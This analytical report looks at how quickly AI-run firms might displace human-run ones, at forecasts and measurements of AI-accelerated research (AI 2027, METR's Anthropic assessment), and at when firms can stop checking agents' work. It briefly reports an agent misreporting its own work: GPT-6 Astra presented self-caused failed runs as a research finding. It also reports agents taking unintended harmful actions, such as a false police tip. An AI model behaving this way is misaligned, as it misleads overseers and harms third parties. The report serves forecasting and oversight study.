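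Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, compared job growth at factories about 1.5 times as productive as their industry's average with job growth at average ones. Among high-tech factories owned by young firms, the more productive ones added jobs 13 percentage points faster per year in the 1980s, 16 points faster in the 1990s and 9 points faster in the 2000s. Among those owned by older high-tech firms, the gap fell from 6 points to 3. If we read these gaps as values of *s*, going from 0.1% to 50% of a market would take 43 years at the fastest rate and 230 years at the slowest.

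An AI-run firm might be far more than 1.5 times as productive as the average firm. If each further 1.5-fold improvement added another 16 points of growth, the firm would need to be about 12 times as productive as the average to reach an *s* of 1, or about 85 times at the 9 points of the 2000s. These numbers are only a rough guide, because they extend the relationship far beyond the factories that Decker and colleagues studied. But they suggest that an AI-run pump maker with half its rivals' costs would take decades to replace them if customers and investors responded as they have in the past.

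Retail had a large and lasting productivity gap. According to Decker and colleagues, single-shop firms' share of American retail sales and jobs fell from half in 1977 to a third in 2007, almost entirely because of big national chains that were about 35% more productive. The ratio of other retailers' share to that of single-shop firms therefore doubled in thirty years, which gives an *s* of about 0.02.

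Dosi and colleagues divided productivity growth in US, British, French and German manufacturing industries between 2000 and 2007 into improvements within firms and shifts of employment between firms. The shifts contributed 10% or less of the growth in the median industry of every country, and their contribution was slightly negative in Germany. Differences in productivity explained only 14 to 19% of the variation in how fast firms' sales grew, and nearly all of that came from firms that were improving rather than firms that were already ahead. This suggests that industries have mostly become more productive because their existing firms changed, which favors existing firms converting to AI over AI-run firms replacing them. But Dosi and colleagues couldn't identify openings and closures in their data, and new AI-run firms would first appear as openings.

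History may also understate *s* because most productivity advantages fade. In the studies Syverson surveys, a factory typically keeps 60 to 80% of its lead from one year to the next, so between a fifth and a half remains after three years. An AI-run firm that kept its advantage would have much longer to grow.

### AI-native companies in 2025 and 2026

AI-native companies, which are built around AI from the start, are the closest thing today to AI-run firms. People still manage them, but these companies show how much faster a firm can grow when it has no old routines to change.

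Web Strategist's *Lean Unicorn Club* (2025) gives an average revenue of $3.4 million per employee for the top ten lean AI startups, 5.6 times the $610,000 at traditional software companies. Because the list includes only successful startups, the comparison is weak evidence about the typical AI-native firm. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, found that AI-native startups were 25% smaller than other startups of the same industry and age at comparable valuations, or about a third more value per employee. The difference in size is larger in service industries such as healthcare and media, where HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that AI-native startups have around 30% of their peers' headcount.

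Revenue per employee is a poor measure of competitive advantage. Epoch AI points out that it depends heavily on the sector, and it also leaves out the cost of AI. If a firm replaces a $100,000 employee with $100,000 of computing, its revenue per employee rises, but it can't charge customers any less. In a survey by the investment firm High Alpha, *Does It Pay to Be AI-Native?*, AI-native software companies had a median gross margin of 75%, compared with 80% for companies that had added AI to existing software.

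The speed of selection depends on how much faster AI-run firms grow than human-run ones, and growth rates vary widely. According to the website Manthan, the company behind the AI coding tool Cursor went from $100 million in annual recurring revenue to $2 billion in the 13 months to February 2026, a continuously compounded growth rate of about 2.8 per year. If the growth rate of AI-run firms as a group exceeded that of the rest by this much, they would go from 0.1% to half of a market in two and a half years. But Cursor is one of the fastest-growing companies in a market that was itself expanding very quickly, and it didn't have to take each new customer from a human-run rival.

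High Alpha provides a more typical comparison, adding each company's growth rate to its profit margin. The median total was 34% for AI-native companies and 22% for the others. If faster growth explained the whole difference, *s* would be 0.12 and the takeover would take 58 years. The growth gap is probably somewhat larger than 12 points, since AI-native companies have lower gross margins, but even with a gap of 20 points the takeover would take 35 years.

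So far, AI companies have not been closing in large numbers. SimpleClosure, a company that helps startups wind down, reports in *The H1 2026 Shutdown Report* (2026) that AI companies made up 14.4% of the closures it handled in the first half of 2026, compared with 27.3% for companies selling ordinary business software. *The State of Consumer AI* (Bellomo and Waldock, 2026) reports a survival rate of 97.1% for consumer-AI companies at Series B, by which point a startup has usually raised several rounds of funding.

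These numbers may reflect investors' willingness to keep funding AI companies more than customers' loyalty. AI companies received 86% of American venture capital in the first half of 2026, and a well-funded company can survive for years without a profit. SimpleClosure expects the fate of recent AI startups to become clear over the next two to three years. Its figures also can't give a failure rate, because they count the clients that closed but not the AI companies still open.

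### Patel's case for much faster growth

All these growth rates come from firms made up largely of people, who are hard to copy. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argues that fully automated firms would grow at unprecedented speed because they could copy all their workers. Patel assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can, and his argument doesn't address when such AI will arrive. He is 25% sure that his account is roughly right.

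The scalability asymmetries that Kulveit and colleagues describe include cheap copies of a single AI worker, but a firm could also copy a whole team that had worked well together and give each copy a different project. Patel expects copying to change management even more than other work. He imagines copies of an AI chief executive replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers, reviewing every piece of code and handling every negotiation.

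Patel also expects a central AI to absorb what all its copies learn, in a process he calls merging. If the pump company's AI buyer found that one foundry's castings crack in cold weather, the AI designing the next pump would know it too. The firm could then make cheap specialist models through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A successful firm could even copy itself, with its culture and working methods intact, and put more money into the copies that did best.

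There is good evidence that ordinary firms struggle to copy what works. Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues (2017), in *What Drives Differences in Management?*, surveyed 32,000 American factories and found that 40% of the variation in management practices was between factories of the same firm. Many companies evidently fail to run all their factories as well as their best one. However, management practices accounted for only about a fifth of the spread in productivity, so copying good management perfectly would remove only part of that spread.

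A bigger problem with applying Patel's argument to selection is that old firms may be able to buy the same AI. If the human-run pump company can rent the same AI engineers as its new rival, copying helps both and *s* may hardly change. New firms gain an advantage only if they can use the AI better or if nobody will sell it to their competitors. Patel expects industry-specific data and intellectual property to matter more once talent is easy to copy. General Motors could clone Tesla's engineers, he writes, but not the millions of hours of driving data they used. In many industries, the old firms have such data. The pump company has thirty years of warranty claims that show which seals fail, while a new pump maker has none.

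Patel doesn't assume that one automated firm would take over the economy. Easy communication between AI copies would let firms grow much larger, but they would still need profits and losses to show whether their plans were working. A company that grew too large could pursue internal goals that had little to do with what customers wanted. This feedback can also be slow. A million AI engineers could design a better seal in an afternoon and test it in a machine that simulates years of use, but they would have to wait several winters to learn how it holds up in people's gardens.

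### Customers, licenses and factories

Some obstacles delay a new firm only once. If an AI-run insurer has to wait 18 months for a license, it reaches half the market 18 months later. That adds about 4% to a takeover that would otherwise take 35 years, but about two thirds to one that would take 2.3 years. Scenarios with very fast growth are therefore the most sensitive to ordinary waiting times.

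Other obstacles limit growth every year. With an *s* of 1 in a market of constant size, a small AI-run pump maker would need to multiply its factory capacity by about 2.7 each year. If it earned 20% a year on its factory and reinvested everything, it could expand by only a fifth and would have to raise the rest of the money from investors. Investors have plenty of money for AI, but SimpleClosure reports that 87.5% of American startup funding in the first half of 2026 went into deals of at least $100 million, so a small pump maker might struggle to raise any. It could instead pay existing factories to make its pumps, though people might still run those factories.

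Customers may be harder to get than money. Syverson (2004) uses the example of factory-made ice, which is much the same wherever it comes from but expensive to transport. Buyers can't easily switch to a distant supplier, so a badly run local plant can keep their business. Contracts have a similar effect. If garden centers choose their pump supplier every three years, the old pump makers can't lose more than about a third of their customers in a year, however good the new firms are. This limit makes no difference while AI-run firms are small and need to win only a few customers, but with an *s* of 1, it starts to slow them down once they have a third of the market.

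A buyer also has to trust that the new firm will survive to honor a ten-year warranty. One in five new establishments closes within a year, so a garden center has good reason to be careful, and an AI-run firm can't copy a long track record. It could more easily sell products that customers can judge immediately, such as advertisements or simple software, which also require no license or factory. The value of *s* could therefore be above 1 in some industries and below 0.1 in others. The pump company might buy all its advertising from AI-run firms within a few years and still get its castings from a human-run foundry decades later.

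## Capability thresholds in forecasts of automated AI laboratories

A firm can automate its own work without first winning customers. In the fastest forecasts, an AI laboratory hands its research over to its AI within nine months because the AI crosses a series of capability thresholds, each of which shortens the time needed to reach the next.

### Nine months at OpenBrain

The laboratory in *AI 2027* is an imaginary company called OpenBrain. It trains its AI to be especially good at AI research, so each model helps to build its successor. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this help with a "progress multiplier". If the multiplier is 1.5, the company makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments to run. It applies only to progress in algorithms, which they consider about half of all AI progress. The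 other half comes from more computing power, which grows at its usual rate in the scenario.

AI 2027 dates each milestone by estimating how long people would need to reach it from the previous one without AI, then shortening that time according to how much AI would speed up the work. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. By August, the fictional company OpenBrain has a superhuman researcher, an AI that can do all the mental work of the best human AI researcher, faster and more cheaply. An AI vastly better than the best researcher follows in November, and superintelligence in December.

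| Date | What the AI can do | Multiplier | What OpenBrain's people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Solve well-specified coding problems | 1.5 | Give the AI small pieces of work and manage it closely |
| January 2027 | Research engineering, almost as well as the top experts | 3 | Each manage a team of AIs |
| March 2027 | Any coding task | 4 | Manage the AI coders and choose the experiments |
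| June 2027 | Run most of the research | 10 | Try to keep up; only the best still add much |
| September 2027 | AI research, better than any person | 50 | Oversee the AIs much as a board oversees a company |

If each multiplier from March onward holds until the next one in the table, OpenBrain makes 16 years' worth of algorithmic progress by December, more than three quarters of it in the last three months. If the multiplier stayed at 10 from June, the same progress would take 21 months from March, and if it stayed at 4 throughout, it would take four years. So whether the handover takes months or years depends on each new model continuing to raise the multiplier.

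Faster coding might not speed up AI research by the same amount. In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed by March 2027. Its algorithmic progress is only four times as fast, because it still has to run experiments and decide which ones are worth running. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes a similar point about real laboratories. If work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. A team that spends half its time on other work, for example, can at most double its output.

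Researchers may also run out of improvements to find. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a field in which human scientists would reach hard limits after five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, AI would reach the same limits in 18 to 37 days, and progress would then level off.

OpenBrain keeps its engineers in March because they are good at managing AI coders and still have better "research taste" (judgment about what to study and which experiments to run). But people need several days to check what the AI does in one day. By June, the AI copies form something like a corporation inside the company, with its own subdivisions and managers. The remaining researchers work in shifts around the clock, and the AIs often respond to their ideas by saying they tested them three weeks ago and they didn't work. Some employees slow the research down by micromanaging it. The AI also starts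 to advise executives on how to allocate resources, and they trust it more as its short-term advice proves good.

In this report's terms, OpenBrain goes from supervised agents to AI management of its research in about half a year. People can still stop the AI, and a committee votes in October on whether to keep using it.

### A milestone based on a company's preference

The AI Futures Project now forecasts an "Automated Coder" as well as the superhuman coder, a milestone defined by skill. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder by a company's preference: the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

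This definition ties capability to a firm's decision. The AI has to be worth more to the company than all its engineers, so a high test score isn't enough. An AI wouldn't qualify if it wrote excellent code but cost too much to run, or if its mistakes took longer to fix than the code took to write.

But a firm can reach the milestone without laying off anyone, because it doesn't have to choose between its staff and its AI. In June 2027, losing its people would slow OpenBrain's research by half, while losing AI would cut its algorithmic progress to a tenth. The company would therefore rather lose its people, but it would still be foolish to fire them. The pump company might likewise prefer its AI to its ten buyers and still employ all ten, because they know which foundries exaggerate how soon they can deliver.

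The definition of an Automated Coder also leaves out who approves the code and who is responsible when it fails. It doesn't cover the rest of the company either, so an AI laboratory could have an Automated Coder while people still made every decision about budgets, products and hiring. Outsiders would also have trouble telling when the milestone had been reached, because it depends on what executives would do in a situation they will never face.

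### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027 in the scenario; Eli Lifland, one of its authors, had a median of 2030 |
| July 2025 | Superhuman coder | Median moves 1.5 years later |
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: early 2032 |
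| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2027, if progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027, according to all the forecasters |

In April 2026, the group gave several reasons for moving its dates earlier. New models had continued the fast growth in time horizons, and Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. After seeing Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from completing tasks that take a skilled person three years to completing tasks that take one year, both with an 80% success rate. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new doubling time. About a third of the change in his forecast therefore came from a new guess about the threshold, and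 nobody can check that guess until an AI crosses the threshold.

By August, the group estimated that real progress was 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and its forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. The forecasts changed sharply after METR published measurements from inside Anthropic.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much AI speeds up a leading laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use.

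METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main evidence is an index that combines many test results. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for this gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

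A laboratory may get faster by hiring more people or buying more computers, as well as by using AI. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Readers can't check much of this for themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic's own estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while the central estimate in its private report was just below a twofold speedup.

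Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. They put this five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. The result is sensitive to where the true figure lies in METR's range. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.2 at the bottom of the range and 2.5 at the top.

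All the forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

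Lifland and colleagues reached these dates by several methods, with results from February 2027 to mid-2028. Extending the recent trend in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, even if automation doesn't speed up research any further. Extending Anthropic employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Because the methods rely heavily on data from one company, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.) METR's finding is a good reason to take the early dates seriously, though most of the progress in *AI 2027* happens at multipliers far above any that METR measured, where new bottlenecks could appear.

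The forecasts also assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause and would welcome a slowdown that made their dates too early. If a superhuman researcher hasn't appeared by the end of 2027, judging the forecasts will depend on whether the laboratories were still going as fast as they could.

### Google DeepMind's report

A month before METR published its assessment, Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

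People's continued involvement is evidence about the stage of delegation, but not about how fast the laboratory works. Suppose an engineer used to spend ten hours on each code change and now spends one hour steering an AI through it. If nine in ten changes still need that hour and the rest need no one, the average change takes 54 minutes of human time, about an eleventh of what it took before. A laboratory could therefore be much more productive while people still supervised nearly all its agents.

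Research as a whole has not accelerated, which is stronger evidence that AI has not made a large difference. However, AI research may be getting harder, in which case a laboratory would need more help each year just to keep its old pace. AI could then be helping a great deal even if the pace of research did not increase.

This might explain why DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, later emphasized AI's contribution. In a late November interview, covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. By this he meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. He could be right even if progress as a whole were no faster than before. The laboratory may also have changed in the weeks between the safety report and the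 interview, or a safety report and an interview about new products may encourage different emphases.

Anthropic may have automated more of its research than the other company, or more of the kind that improves scores on well-specified tasks. If so, crossing a capability threshold doesn't have the same effect everywhere, even among AI laboratories. Two companies with similar models can get different amounts of help from them, depending on how they organize the work.

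### From the laboratory to the economy

The wider economy in *AI 2027* changes more slowly than OpenBrain, though still very fast. In the version where OpenBrain keeps using its most advanced AI, superintelligence spreads through the economy from mid-2028. People lose their jobs while the economy grows at an extraordinary rate. America and China set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and directs construction workers in every detail. By the end of 2028, the zones are producing a million robots a month. By late 2029, many leaders and managers are only pretending to do their jobs.

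When the company slows down instead, superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and the economy changes in much the same way. *AI 2027* describes robot production in more detail in this version. AI designs the robots at superhuman speed, but people still have to buy, assemble and transport the machines that make them. Converting a tenth of America's car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that this conversion would be faster than any in the past, but they think it is plausible because superintelligences could guide every worker by phone and track every delivery.

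Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes the result as an economy mostly automated by about 2029. If robot production doubled from a million a month during 2029, that year's output would be about 17 million robots, compared with roughly 160 million workers in the United States alone. Most of the automation would therefore have to be in office work, unless each robot replaced several people.

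Even in this scenario, the speed of the wider handover depends on governments as well as on AI's abilities. Governments waive the usual rules in the special zones because they are in an arms race. New medicines still have to pass through the American drug regulator, and they do so faster than ever before but "excruciatingly" slowly by the standards of the AI that invents them.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks to AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulation and the time needed to build factories. The main argument of *AI 2027* is about the first kind, since smarter researchers can get more out of the same computers. METR's measurements also concern the first kind, so even if they are exactly right, they are of little use for predicting how soon a hospital will let AI run its wards.

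An AI laboratory is unusually easy to automate. Its work is almost entirely digital, many experiments give results within hours or days, and the people who use the AI can improve it when it fails. A laboratory also needs little outside approval to change how it does research.

A hospital lacks most of these advantages. AI can handle its billing and appointments, but someone has to wash patients, take blood and operate. Doctors may need years to find out whether a treatment worked, and they can't quickly test many versions of it on patients. Most hospitals buy their software, so when it fails they must wait for the supplier to fix it. Many changes also need approval from regulators or licensed staff.

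Slow feedback alone would make AI speed up some projects much less than others. If a research project needs four weeks of thinking and a one-week experiment, AI that thinks 50 times as fast reduces the total from 35 days to less than 8. When a hospital spends a month planning a new treatment and then follows patients for a year, the same AI reduces the total only from 13 months to just over 12.

A bank is more like an AI laboratory because nearly all its work is digital. It also finds out quickly whether a payment went through, and often within weeks whether it was fraudulent. But it may take years to learn that an AI has been approving bad mortgages, and by then the bank could have made thousands of them. Large banks employ many programmers but generally don't train the most capable models themselves. Financial regulators can also question how banks use AI to make decisions.

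A builder has digital drawings, budgets and schedules, but most of the work happens on sites that differ from one another. Bad foundations may take years to crack. Small building firms rarely have anyone who could adapt an AI, and they still need planning permission and inspections, however quickly they finish the drawings.

*Advanced AI Possible Futures* includes a scenario in which such differences keep the handover slow. Firms quickly adopt AI for simple uses such as translation, but need years to fit it into complex business processes because they have to customize it, review its security and train their staff. AI also remains unreliable in this scenario, so the scenario doesn't show how long the same work would take with the AI that Lifland and colleagues expect.

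Far better AI could do much of the customizing and training itself, and could also lead many firms to start at the same time. If AI able to do all white-collar work arrives before 2028, a hospital's billing office, a bank's loan department and a builder's estimators could all reach their thresholds for handing over work within months of one another. Fast progress in the laboratories would then let other firms begin sooner, without making each firm's handover equally fast.

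The pump company's purchasing department might be among the quickest to follow, because its work is digital and no regulator has to approve an order for seals. But the company buys its AI from someone else, and it won't learn whether the AI chose a good foundry until the castings arrive six weeks later.

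## How reliable an agent must be before a firm stops checking its work

The pump company doesn't have to wait for an AI buyer that never makes mistakes. Reviewing an order costs money and catches only some of the errors, so once mistakes are rare enough, the company saves more by skipping the review than it loses through the extra mistakes. If money is all that matters, a firm should drop a check when

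*c* > *p* × *L* × *d*

Here *c* is the cost of the check, *p* is the share of the AI's work that contains an error, *L* is what an error costs if nobody catches it, and *d* is the share of errors the checker catches.

Suppose a review costs $20 and catches 80% of errors. The table shows the error rate below which the review costs more than it saves.

| Mistake | Loss if nobody catches it | Review stops paying below an error rate of |
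|---|---|---|
| Cardboard arrives late | $100 | 25% |
| Seals are the wrong size | $1,000 | 2.5% |
| Castings are the wrong alloy | $5,000 | 0.5% |
| A new foundry goes bankrupt | $100,000 | 0.025% |

The same AI could therefore buy cardboard without supervision years before it buys castings, even if it is equally good at both.

The formula determines whether to check the AI's work, not whether to use the AI. At an error rate just under 25%, late cardboard would cost the company almost $25 an order. If a human buyer's time costs $20 an order and the buyer makes almost no mistakes, while the AI costs $1 an order, the company should keep the buyer until the AI's error rate falls below about 19%.

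Firms may also drop a check for reasons other than better AI. The cost of a check includes the delay it causes, which matters more as the rest of the work speeds up. One study of coding agents, listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), found that a bottleneck in human review used up the efficiency gains. Reviewers may also catch fewer errors once they rarely find any. If the pump company's buyers catch only 40% of the wrong castings, the review stops being worth its cost once the error rate falls below 1%, instead of 0.5%.

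The loss per error depends on who pays for it, and it can be much larger than the value of the task. An agent with an email account and a web browser can do damage that has nothing to do with its job. AI Forecast Ledger also lists an Anthropic report on unintended actions by its AI, which gave Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications on a government website. If the AI that buys cardboard can also write to every supplier, its worst mistake could cost far more than $100. The company can reduce that risk by restricting the AI's access.

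A firm can also keep checking some of the work. The pump company might review only the orders above $2,000, or one order in ten. Reviewing one in ten would catch only about 8% of the errors, but the buyers would eventually notice if the AI started to make more errors.

### Proving that mistakes are rare

To use the formula, a firm has to know the error rate, and rare errors take a long time to measure. If the AI got 0.5% of casting orders wrong, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting 600 in a row right. The company might therefore want to see 600 correct orders in a row before it stops checking, which would take a year at 50 orders a month. To show that the AI chooses a bad foundry less than 0.025% of the time, the company would need about 12,000 good choices in a row, which would take 6,000 years if it chose a foundry twice a year.

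AI companies also release new models every few months, and a new model may make different mistakes. The pump company then has to start counting again or keep an older model that it trusts. Its software supplier could combine results from thousands of customers, which would help with seals and cardboard but less with foundries, because each customer needs different castings.

Firms can therefore collect evidence quickly on routine orders but only slowly on managers' decisions. They might accept unsupervised agents for routine orders long before they have comparable evidence on AI managers. But firms trust human managers on the basis of references and a few years of results, rather than 12,000 trial decisions, and they may be willing to trust an AI on similar grounds.

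### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known measure of what agents can do unaided is the time horizon. METR gives an agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs it six times on each. It pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the same tasks, and records how long they take. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person would need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

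The time horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's test has few tasks that the newest models can't do, so its estimates of their time horizons are imprecise. In February 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put it at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January, when the record was about five hours, that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

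METR has since added harder tasks, including some that would take people far longer and some that require more judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from the new set in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

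This difference matters for firms because laboratories can most easily train AI on tasks whose answers a computer can check, which include writing code but not choosing a foundry.

### From 50% to 99%

An agent that fails half the time is useful without supervision only if its failures cost very little. To estimate how long an agent takes to get from 50% to 99%, the simplest assumption is a constant failure rate, which means that every extra minute of a task carries the same risk. An agent with a 50% time horizon of *H* then completes a task of length *t* with probability

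2^(−*t*/*H*)

An agent with a 24-hour horizon at 50% success would then have a horizon of about 21 minutes at 99%. To do 24-hour tasks with 99% success, it would need its horizon to grow about 69-fold. That is about six doublings, or two years if each takes four months.

METR's measurements suggest that assuming a constant failure rate is too optimistic. At a constant rate, a model's 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, that would be 4 hours 40 minutes, but METR's February estimate was 1 hour 3 minutes. For OpenAI's much older GPT-4, it would be a little over a minute, but METR measured 37 seconds. Both models fail on short tasks more often than a constant rate would predict.

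METR's curve allows for this. On it, the ratio of successes to failures falls by the same factor each time the task doubles in length. The table extends the curve through the two February estimates for Opus 4.6 and applies its shape to an agent with a 24-hour horizon at 50% success. The waiting times assume the horizon doubles every four months.

| Success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Wait until it reaches 24 hours | Horizon on METR's curve | Wait until it reaches 24 hours |
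|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.7 hours | 7 months | 1.7 hours | 15 months |
| 90% | 3.6 hours | 11 months | 22 minutes | 2 years |
| 99% | 21 minutes | 2 years | 14 seconds | 4 years |

The 14-second estimate is uncertain because METR later corrected a mistake in its method that affected its estimates, and because a small change in the shape of the curve greatly changes the 99% horizon. With the shape of GPT-4's curve, the 99% horizon would be about three minutes and the wait about three years. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It does expect horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace.

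Failures also aren't spread evenly across tasks of the same length. When METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a firm could tell in advance which tasks its agent always gets right, it could stop checking those now, years before the average reached 99%. Running the agent again and comparing the answers might help with the tasks where results vary, but not with those it always gets wrong.

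### Tests on real work

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do any eight-hour job. METR's test tasks come mainly from software, have clear instructions and don't depend on knowing a company or its customers. One task in GDPval, a test of office work that Epoch AI compares with other tests, is to prepare a quote for medical equipment from a spreadsheet of prices and standards available online. An account manager might also know that the client always asks for a discount, and so start with a higher price.

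The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients have paid freelancers to do, in fields from architecture to video animation. The company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, had people judge whether the agents' results were at least as good as the freelancers' work. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Six months later the best score was still under 5%, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

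The increase is very large, but Fable 5.2 still fails on 59% of the projects. If a $20 review catches 80% of the failures, a client should check the work whenever a failed project would cost more than about $43.

Some failures are much cheaper to catch than others. Scale AI analyzed hundreds of failures from the first tests and found that 45.6% involved work below a professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed work, such as a video that stopped early or an empty folder. A simple program can detect an empty folder, but it may take an architect to notice that a staircase is too steep. As AI improves, a firm might therefore automate the cheap checks first and keep paying experts for the rest.

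Epoch AI has tested AI on its own employees' work. In an early attempt in February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho counted a task as complete only if he would use the result in practice, and the AI failed all his tasks. One was to move an article from Google Docs to two websites. Epoch AI reports that the AI moved some of the text to one of them but handled the footnotes badly. Ho gave AI a 50% chance of completing the whole task by mid-2028.

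In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had its own workspace and about as much context as a new employee. Each model got one attempt at each task, with no human help. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

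The newest models did no better. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found in November that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A firm that used the index to choose between them would have missed most of that difference.

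A model can score well on the parts of every task and still fail every task, because one bad part may spoil the whole. If a task has ten requirements and the AI has a 95% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only 60% of the time. To meet all ten 99% of the time, it needs a 99.9% chance on each. Upwork, a freelance marketplace, applied a similar standard to 322 jobs that people had already completed for clients. Experts wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job, and an agent had to meet every critical one, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*.

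Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now uses AI for part of this work. Epoch didn't wait for 99% reliability, presumably because anyone can see at a glance when a chart is wrong and make another.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI laboratories have started to publish how well agents do the laboratories' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). An agent can therefore be far more reliable at one job than at another, even in the same laboratory.

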